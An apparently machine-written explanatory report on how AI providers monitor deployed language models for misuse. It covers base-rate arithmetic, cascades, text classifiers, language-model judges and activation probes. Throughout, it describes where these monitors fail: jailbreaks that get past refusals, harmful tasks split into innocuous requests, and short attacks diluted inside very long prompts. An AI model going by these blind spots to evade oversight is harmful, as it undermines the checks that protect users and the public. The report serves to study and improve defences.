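# Monitoring deployed language models for misuse: what a provider can and cannot detect

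## What provider-side monitoring is and why providers need it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text, which lets it answer questions, draft letters, write software and operate other programs. Most people use such a model through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and offers it in an app or through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are providers. A small part of what their users ask for is misuse, such as fraud, malware, harassment or, in the worst case, help with a weapon. In provider-side monitoring, the provider checks traffic for misuse, both while the model is answering and afterwards. The provider can do this because all the traffic passes through its servers, so it can't monitor a model that people download and run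 on their own machines. A monitor is any automated system that scores usage for signs of misuse, and a flag is its decision that a conversation, an account or a group of accounts needs further attention.

### The path of a request

When a user types a prompt into an app, the app sends it to the provider's servers along with an identifier for the account, the earlier part of the conversation and any standing instructions from the app's developer. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the tokens usually appear on the user's screen as they come. A model working as an agent can take dozens of steps to handle one request. At each step it produces either text or a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a mail program, and the tool's output is added to the conversation for the next step.

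The provider can act at three points along this path. Before the model answers, a filter can check the prompt, and the model may refuse. While the model is writing its answer, a filter can check the text so far, and a probe can check the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to each token). A probe is a small classifier, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers of this kind that can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure, in which the system adds instructions that steer the model's reply if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. After the answer is sent, the provider can study the record of the conversation and the account's other activity.

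Real-time monitoring consists of checks that finish before or during delivery of the answer, early enough to stop it. Offline monitoring scores stored conversations after delivery. Microsoft runs both for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud. Its content filters run as part of generating the answer, while a separate abuse-monitoring system checks for recurring behaviour and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its report on ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

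A real-time monitor can prevent harm, but it has to assess every request almost at once, using only the text available so far. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that checking each step of an agent's work with a second language model is often too slow and expensive to be practical. Their probe reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though this required an extra graphics processor. An offline monitor can take hours, read the whole conversation and compare it with others. That comparison depends on the provider's records, because the model retains nothing between requests.

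### What blocking leaves over

A payroll clerk may ask a model to write a friendly, well-written email asking staff to confirm their details on the new payroll portal by Friday. A fraudster can make the same request, word for word, and get the same answer, then send the email to the same staff with a link to a fake login page. The sender and the address behind the link make the email phishing, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or money, but the conversation may contain neither. A filter that has only the text must therefore either refuse both people or help both.

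Dual use is use whose content is the same whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful. It is common in the fields that worry providers most. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of biological data that helps a model assist vaccine researchers but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Knowledge of computer security can also serve both purposes. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a simple choice between helping and refusing works poorly for such requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not.

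Sometimes the purpose becomes clear only late in a conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) trace an agent through one long conversation. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and completes the theft at message 68 by mailing the data out. A flag on message 1 would be too early and would disrupt the agent's work for no visible reason, while a flag on message 71 would come after the harm. They therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the first harmful commitment and the completed act. All the monitors they tested did poorly by this measure when a user had split a harmful task into innocuous requests. Other misuse, such as the automated influence operations Anthropic mentions, may look like a violation only when many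 conversations are viewed together.

Filters also fail on requests they should catch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes safety training as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and separate classifiers on inputs and outputs as now standard for the most advanced models. Those layers have gaps too. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. Defences have improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, which still leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

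The harm also happens outside the provider's systems. Once the fraudster has copied the email into a mail program, the provider cannot see the recipients or the stolen passwords. It may hear of the fraud weeks later from a victim, a bank or a security company, and it can then look for the account involved only if it has kept records. The Frontier Model Forum describes logs as a cost-effective way to find patterns that real-time systems miss and to learn what classifiers fail to detect, though it adds that users may not want a company to keep their conversations.

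Acting after the first email has been sent can still prevent many of the later ones, because this kind of fraud depends on repetition. It also shows the provider which filters need fixing. It is a much weaker defence when a single action does the damage because, as Pramod and colleagues note, nobody can call back stolen data.

### What early misuse looked like

Providers also need to watch real usage because they have guessed wrong about what form misuse would take. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020. Its staff had studied the risks of misuse for some years, with particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion deceptively. The company's rules and detection systems at first reflected those expectations and gave high priority to misleading political content and malware.

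By contrast, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some that it had not anticipated and others that were more common than it had expected. Its examples were spam promotions for dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. As an early safeguard, OpenAI had capped the length of generated text because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

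The account does not establish that influence operations were rare. It covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected, without a breakdown by type, and a well-run influence operation is harder to notice than crude spam. The account still shows that a list of dangers drawn up in advance was incomplete, and a filter built from such a list will miss whatever the list omits.

The possible harms from misuse are now much more serious than medical spam. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone create biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a suitably equipped Astra can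 find previously unknown security holes, even in many well-defended systems, and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Monitoring now also affects what the model will do for a particular user. Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The company also warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to security.

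### What a provider can and cannot see

The richest source of information is the text, which includes prompts, answers, uploaded files, and the calls an agent makes to its tools. A provider can also read the model's activations and written reasoning, which no outsider has. It has information about the account too, such as its age, registration details, any earlier violations and, for paid accounts, payment data. The connection reveals a network address and often something about the device. Timing is also useful, and Anthropic compares signs such as unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical patterns of use.

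These data do not include the purpose of a request. A user may state one, but the provider can seldom check it. An account does not establish who is using it either, because people can share accounts or hold more than one. The provider knows even less when the model sits inside another company's product, because the person typing is that company's customer rather than the provider's. Anthropic lets such companies pass on an identifier for each end user, scrambled to protect privacy, and says this helps it pinpoint violations, but sharing the identifier is optional. The provider also cannot see what happens to the output. Under agreements with customers who handle confidential material, it does not keep some of the data that it could in principle examine.

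### From record to action

Monitoring works by gathering partial evidence. The usual sequence is to record usage, score each conversation, combine the scores with other signals from the same account or related ones, investigate the cases that stand out, and act on the findings.

Microsoft has published an outline of how it monitors the OpenAI models on Azure. Classifiers first label prompts and answers by category and severity of harm. A second component looks at the pattern of use, checking how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent. Flagged material may then go to review. By default, another AI model reviews it, and authorised employees step in when that model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft informs the customer by email. Except in severe or recurring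 cases, customers typically get a chance to explain or fix the problem before they risk losing access.

The payroll email shows why the order matters. By itself, it would correctly score close to zero. But suppose a week-old account asks for the same email in the names of forty different employers in one night. No single request is worse than the clerk's, but the combination is hard to explain as a clerk's work, and a human investigator would want to look at it. The investigator might still find that the account belongs to a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, so a flag is only a reason to start an inquiry.

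When monitoring flags possible misuse, a provider can block or change the response, end the session, send the content to human review or, in severe cases, go to law enforcement, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that monitoring user interactions helps developers cut off malicious users, but that some misuse is difficult to detect, enforcement can hinder useful safety research, and evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited.

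### The terms of detection

A monitor typically gives each conversation a score and flags any above a set threshold. Every conversation then falls into one of four groups.

| | Monitor raises a flag | Monitor raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Caught misuse | Missed misuse |
| **Legitimate use** | False alarm | Correctly left alone |

Recall is the share of actual misuse that the monitor flags (top row). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags (bottom row). Precision is the share of flags that are actual misuse (left-hand column). The base rate is the share of all usage that is misuse, whether or not the monitor flags it.

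Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure is of little use without the false positive rate. Alfano and colleagues set their probe and a competing text monitor so that each would flag at most 5% of benign agent sessions in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test data, and the text monitor caught 72.7%. Researchers often fix the false positive rate first because a provider can reasonably interrupt or review only a small fraction of its honest users.

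Precision, by contrast, depends on the base rate of harmful cases, which is low in real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used it to replay a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This figure is only a rough guide to scale, because it counts model outputs labelled by an automated grader, not users with bad intentions. Harmful cases are much more common in test sets. In the main set of split-up tasks that Pramod and colleagues built, 582 of 1,165 conversations are harmful, about half, and they leave out any measure that depends on this proportion. A monitor whose flags are nearly all correct on such a set may produce mostly false alarms in deployment, even with the same recall and false positive rate.

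## Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

If a provider handled 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 were harmful, it would have 100 harmful conversations and 9,999,900 legitimate ones each day. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 of the legitimate ones. Only about 0.9% of the flagged conversations would be harmful (the monitor's precision), even though the monitor would classify about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

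The flags are still very informative, because a flagged conversation is roughly 900 times more likely to be harmful than a random one (about 1 in 112, compared with 1 in 100,000). But harmful conversations are so rare that even a flagged one has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag given misuse, which a test can measure, into the probability of misuse given a flag, which a reviewer needs. A flag can arise in two ways. The conversation is harmful and the monitor catches it, with probability base rate × recall, or the conversation is legitimate and the monitor flags it anyway, with probability (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Precision is the first of these as a share of both:

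precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of misuse after a flag equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the flag's likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and the likelihood ratio is 900, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 111. Most flags are correct only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of legitimate conversations for each harmful one, here about 100,000.

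People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and neglect how rare the condition is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, traces this base-rate fallacy to 1973 work by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000) brought the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems search a network's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, producing a million log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate would be 2 intrusion records in every 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,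 at most about 2% would be real.

The officer's tolerance for false alarms mattered as much as the arithmetic. Axelsson assumed that the officer would accept half the alarms being false, and considered this generous. No experiments had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting the device at that rate. Axelsson therefore expected an officer to start ignoring all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate, a problem that hiring more reviewers does not solve.

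Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting the requirement, though it was unclear whether their results would hold on real networks. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease over time, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption, but the conclusion holds for any plausible value.

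### Adding a second stage

Unlike Axelsson's lone officer, a provider can use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a slower monitor that needs more. Suppose the second monitor in the example has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 81 of the 90 true flags and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and the second monitor has to read only about one conversation in a thousand. However, overall recall falls to 81%, because a harmful conversation now has to trigger both monitors.

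This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so that a false alarm by the first stage on a legitimate conversation doesn't make one by the second more likely, and the same holds for misses on harmful conversations. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, shows that the two recalls then multiply, as do the two false positive rates. The likelihood ratios also multiply, giving 900 × 90 = 81,000, just short of the 100,000 needed for most flags to be right.

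The assumption is doubtful because the legitimate conversations that reach the second stage are those the first has already flagged, and these are harder to clear than ordinary ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are harder to classify. In the invented example, suppose the second stage repeats one in ten of the first stage's false alarms and wrongly flags the rest at its usual rate of 1%. About 1,090 false flags then remain instead of 100, and precision drops from 45% to 7%.

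Language models often share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

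Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of safety checks in a setting closer to monitoring, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When a judge was paired with a set of 174 text-matching rules, both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rules were no stronger than the judges, and they missed 52.9% of actions of unfamiliar kinds, but they tended to miss different actions than the judge did.

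Yang's figures concern misses in a system where any one check can stop an action. In a cascade, where both stages must agree, shared misses reduce the loss of recall, but shared false alarms are a problem because the second stage fails to remove them. The practical advice still applies. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that uses another provider's model, another kind of evidence or a rule-based check. Given Kim and colleagues' findings, changing only the provider is probably the weakest of these options.

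### What a balanced test set hides

On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate conversations, the first-stage monitor would correctly flag 900 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag one legitimate one, a precision of 99.9%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on live traffic is 0.9%.

In eleven evaluations of detectors for abnormal or hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. In their own experiment, one detector ranked a random attack above a random legitimate session 87.9% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, 7.6% of its alarms were real attacks, and at 0.1% the figure would be 0.4%. *PreAct-Bench* corrects for the base rate, but it assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, 8,000 times the rate in the invented example.

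A classifier's confidence must also be corrected for the base rate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives how a probability changes when the base rate changes but the harmful and harmless groups are otherwise the same. Suppose a classifier trained on data that were half harmful gives a conversation a 99.9% probability of being harmful, or odds of 999 to 1. If only 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

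These corrections work only if live conversations resemble the test cases within each group, and legitimate traffic varies a good deal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of the harmless prompts from one public collection of chats. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the harmless prompts from another collection. If the false-positive rate were three times the estimate, the example's first-stage precision would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

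Small tests cannot establish a low false positive rate. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, found no false flags in three categories with 115 to 118 harmless English cases each, but the data could not rule out a false positive rate as high as 3.2%. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 370,000 harmless conversations with no flags. A large provider has that much traffic, but few outside researchers do.

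### The trade-off curve and the best possible test

A monitor has one false positive rate and one recall at each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false positive rate for every threshold. It runs from zero on both axes, where the monitor flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Random flagging produces a straight diagonal between these points, so a useful monitor's curve must rise above that line.

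For rare misuse, nearly all of the ROC curve is irrelevant. If a provider can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, only the leftmost thousandth of the chart matters. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using artificial data with one attack for every hundred harmless cases. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses.

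Some monitors cannot operate at very low false positive rates. If a monitor gives some benign conversations the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will also flag them, so the false positive rate cannot fall below their share. Pramod and colleagues discarded one design because about a quarter of benign conversations got the maximum score. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a classifier for requests and responses, reports a related problem with reasoning models, whose scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1. The paper's comparison allows a false positive rate of 5%, which would mean 500,000 false flags a day in the invented example.

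There is also a limit on how good any monitor can be with given evidence. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, at any fixed false positive rate, the highest recall comes from a likelihood-ratio test. Such a test asks how much more often a piece of evidence occurs in misuse than in legitimate use, and flags the cases where this ratio is highest. Another invented example shows why. Suppose conversations show one of four patterns:

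| Pattern | Share of misuse | Share of legitimate use | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| B | 40% | 0.09% | 444 |
| C | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| D | 5% | 94.9% | 0.05 |

With a false positive limit of 0.1%, the provider should flag A and B, for a recall of 70%. Dropping B to make room for C would lower recall. It would free 0.09 percentage points of the false positive limit, enough to flag only about a fiftieth of the conversations with pattern C. Recall would fall by 40 points from losing B and rise by less than half a point from adding C. The general proof uses the same comparison, because any test that departs from the likelihood-ratio order replaces stronger evidence with weaker evidence.

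By Bayes' rule, this order also ranks cases by their probability of misuse, so a change in the base rate moves the best cut-off but doesn't change the ranking. A provider doesn't know the true ratios and has to estimate them from the misuse it has already found, and they will change as users adapt. The result also applies only to the evidence the provider has used. The payroll clerk's email and the fraudster's get the same ratio until the provider adds other evidence, such as the account's history.

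### Choosing a threshold

Review capacity often determines the highest false positive rate a provider can accept. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a system in which human moderators read the highest-scoring posts, as many as their numbers, speed and hours allow. For the invented provider, 25 reviewers reading 40 conversations a day each could cover 1,000. Since almost all flags are false, staying within that limit would require a false positive rate no higher than about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the first-stage monitor's rate. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues allows a false positive rate of up to 10%, which at its maximum would send these reviewers a million conversations a day.

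Capacity says how many cases people can examine, but not what the provider should do to a user. For that, Elkan starts from the cost of each error. If the probability of misuse is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and not acting has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice once p reaches

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

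This minimum can lie well below one half. Elkan's illustration is a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. It can also lie far above one half when the action does serious harm to an innocent person. The following costs are invented and only their ratios matter:

| Action | False alarm : miss | Minimum probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
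| Quietly queue for review | 1 : 199 | 0.5% |
| Block one answer | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Ban the account | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Report the user to police | 49 : 1 | 98% |

Mistakenly sending a conversation to a review queue takes a few minutes of work and some of the user's privacy. A mistaken block may waste the user's afternoon, a mistaken ban may cut off a business, and a mistaken report may bring police to someone's door. The harm from a miss also depends on the action, because a provider that doesn't report a user can still ban the account. On these numbers, a typical first-stage flag, with a 0.9% chance of being misuse, justifies only a place in the queue. A flag that survives the second stage, with a 45% chance, would justify a block but not a ban. These percentages are averages, so the chance is lower for a conversation that barely crosses the threshold.

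If the provider banned every user flagged at the first stage, it would ban people over about 10,000 legitimate conversations a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Providers set different thresholds for different responses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it described the model's real-time checks on biology and cybersecurity as "deliberately conservative" and acknowledged that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Many of the blocked requests go to a less capable model instead, so a false alarm does less harm and a lower threshold is reasonable. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a much more demanding standard for contacting police: an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others",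 assessed by a human first. That standard also covers how serious and how close the harm is, which a probability of misuse does not measure. Acting on a flag can do harm even when the flag is correct. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### How far better models help

One might object that all this describes poor classifiers, and that better models will make the problem go away. The required improvement is easy to calculate. With recall at 90% and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the invented provider would see the following:

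| False positive rate | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 90% |

Most flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell below about 1 in 111,000. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 harmful conversations at the original false positive rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The requirement is less strict for more common misuse. OpenAI roughly estimates that harassment occurs in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a monitor with the example's error rates would have a precision of about 7%.

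Stronger models can cut false alarms a great deal, though not reliably. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same monitoring prompt on Llama 3.3, an older open model, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On one benchmark, switching to Claude lowered the false positive rate from 17.3% to 3.8% with almost no loss of recall, but on another it raised the rate from 22.1% to 31.3%. Even the 3.8% rate would mean about 4,300 false alarms for each true one if 1 in 100,000 cases were misuse. Better models may lower that ratio, and a cascade can lower it further where its stages make different mistakes.

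Dual use limits the precision of any monitor that sees only the text, however capable the model behind it. Suppose every harmful conversation in the example has one legitimate twin with exactly the same text, just as the fraudster's payroll email matches the clerk's. These twins are only 100 of the nearly 10 million legitimate conversations, but the monitor must flag both conversations in each pair or neither, so its precision cannot exceed 50%.

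## How a single conversation is scored

A provider can score a conversation by matching it against a list of terms, running a trained text classifier on it, asking a language model to judge it, or using a probe to read the activations of the model that is answering. Lists capture the least of a text's meaning. Classifiers and judges capture much more, but the provider has to run a second model on all of the text, while a probe uses activations that the answering model has already computed.

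### Lists of files and words

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. A provider that holds hashes of known malware or known illegal images can compute the hash of each upload and check it against them. The check gives a yes or no answer and takes very little computation, and an exact match is almost never a coincidence. But it can only find material that someone has already catalogued. Some image hashes tolerate small edits, but changing one character of a text completely changes its ordinary hash. Hashes are therefore of little use on a language model's answers, because the model writes new text each time.

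Keyword matching searches the text for listed words or patterns. It takes very little computation, and a reviewer can see at once why it raised a flag, but the same words appear in harmful and harmless requests. A list containing "payroll" and "password" would flag the fraudster, the clerk and anyone asking how to recognise a phishing email, but would miss a harmful request that used none of the listed words. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared several ways of detecting harmful text on models that anyone can download. Keyword search, and search for text similar to given examples, generally did worse than single neurons picked from inside the model, which in turn usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A list may still be worth using alongside a language model because the two make different mistakes, as Yang's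 experiment with text-matching rules showed.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled examples. Given a text, it returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to break a rule. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are named after their "constitution", a written set of rules that the company uses to generate artificial training examples.

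The main drawback is having to run a second model over all the traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's account of the system's successor, the 2025 version of these classifiers added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use. It used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself but was harmful as a reply to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time as it is generated, using the prompt as context. In tests, people trying to defeat the system found serious holes about half as often per attempt, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair.

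A trained classifier can still react to single words. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find harmful answers. They chose it over five alternatives partly for its low false positive rate of 1.14%, but some of its false alarms were on harmless answers to prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". A classifier also learns its policy in training, so a provider that changes a rule may have to retrain it on new examples.

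### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a written policy and a conversation and returns a verdict. It can also return a category of harm and a reason, and the provider can change the policy by editing the instructions. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that using a judge on every conversation may double the computing bill if the judge is about as capable as the model it checks.

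That paper, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, also shows that judges have difficulty distinguishing attack from defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short requests for help with a cyberattack and wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless questions about computer security. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 6.7% of the harmless questions but missed 16.0% of the attack requests, so it flagged less but was not clearly more accurate. Eight other versions of the instructions brought no significant improvement. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

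Judges can also be awkward to calibrate. Alfano and colleagues had theirs score each session with a whole number from 0 to 100, so many sessions tied. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 1% of 3,846 harmless sessions, or 38 sessions. Their probe flagged 38, but one judge, Kimi K3, flagged only 23 because the next lower threshold would have added a whole group of tied sessions and exceeded the limit.

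Anthropic has found a way to avoid most of the computation needed to reread a conversation for scoring. While a model answers, it stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, which can be reused for a second question about it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. The output records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

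At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that both models missed. A model that misread a request while answering it may also misread it while assessing it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

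### Probes

Each layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every token. To build a probe, developers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations, and fit a set of weights that separates the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. The simplest probe computes this score at token t:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a_t is the list of activations and w is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. The total, called a logit, can be any number. The logistic function σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of −4 becomes about 2%, 0 becomes 50%, and 4 becomes about 98%.

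Probes need very little computation by the standards of language models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Accuracy doesn't fall in proportion. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

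A probe can still slow the service, because the provider has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. When Alfano and colleagues' Reflection AI probe shared a graphics processor with the model, output at 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs its own probe. Reviewers get only a score from it, with no explanation.

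### Why a probe averages over a window

A probe that scores every token has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, because a single score above the threshold stops the answer. If each token independently had a 1-in-100,000 chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, about 1% of 1,000-token answers would set off a false alarm.

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore learns from the average logit over 16 consecutive tokens, which favours sustained evidence over a single spike. Suppose 15 of the tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12. That one token would score above 99.99% by itself, but the average logit is −3, which gives a score of about 5%, too low to trigger any action. If all 16 tokens had a modest logit of 2, the score would be 88%. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing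 only one number.

The probe is trained on labels for whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If two exchanges have the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without penalty, while training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting each made the probe harder to defeat, and the two together worked best.

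### Long prompts and long conversations

Averaging over too much text creates the opposite problem, because it dilutes a short harmful request. A 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code contributes only one part in 9,000 to an average over the whole prompt. The Gemini researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, up to about a million tokens, and on conversations that become malicious over several turns.

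| Monitor | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in very long prompts | Missed: attacks over several turns | Wrongly flagged: ordinary very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
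| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Using only the highest-scoring tokens prevents dilution, but it again lets a few odd tokens distort the result. One variant of that design flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers chose the ten-token window for further experiments because it is short enough for a brief harmful passage to determine the score and long enough to limit the effect of a single odd token. Training directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times as much compute.

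The window helps much less when an attack builds up gradually over a conversation. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of those attacks, roughly twice the share that the judge missed, probably because the harm lies in how the turns relate and no ten-token stretch contains it. The study covered only prompts, not answers, and only cyber misuse. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

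### Joining a probe to a classifier

The first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used two text classifiers, the first needing about a third as much compute as the second. The developers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, so it sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

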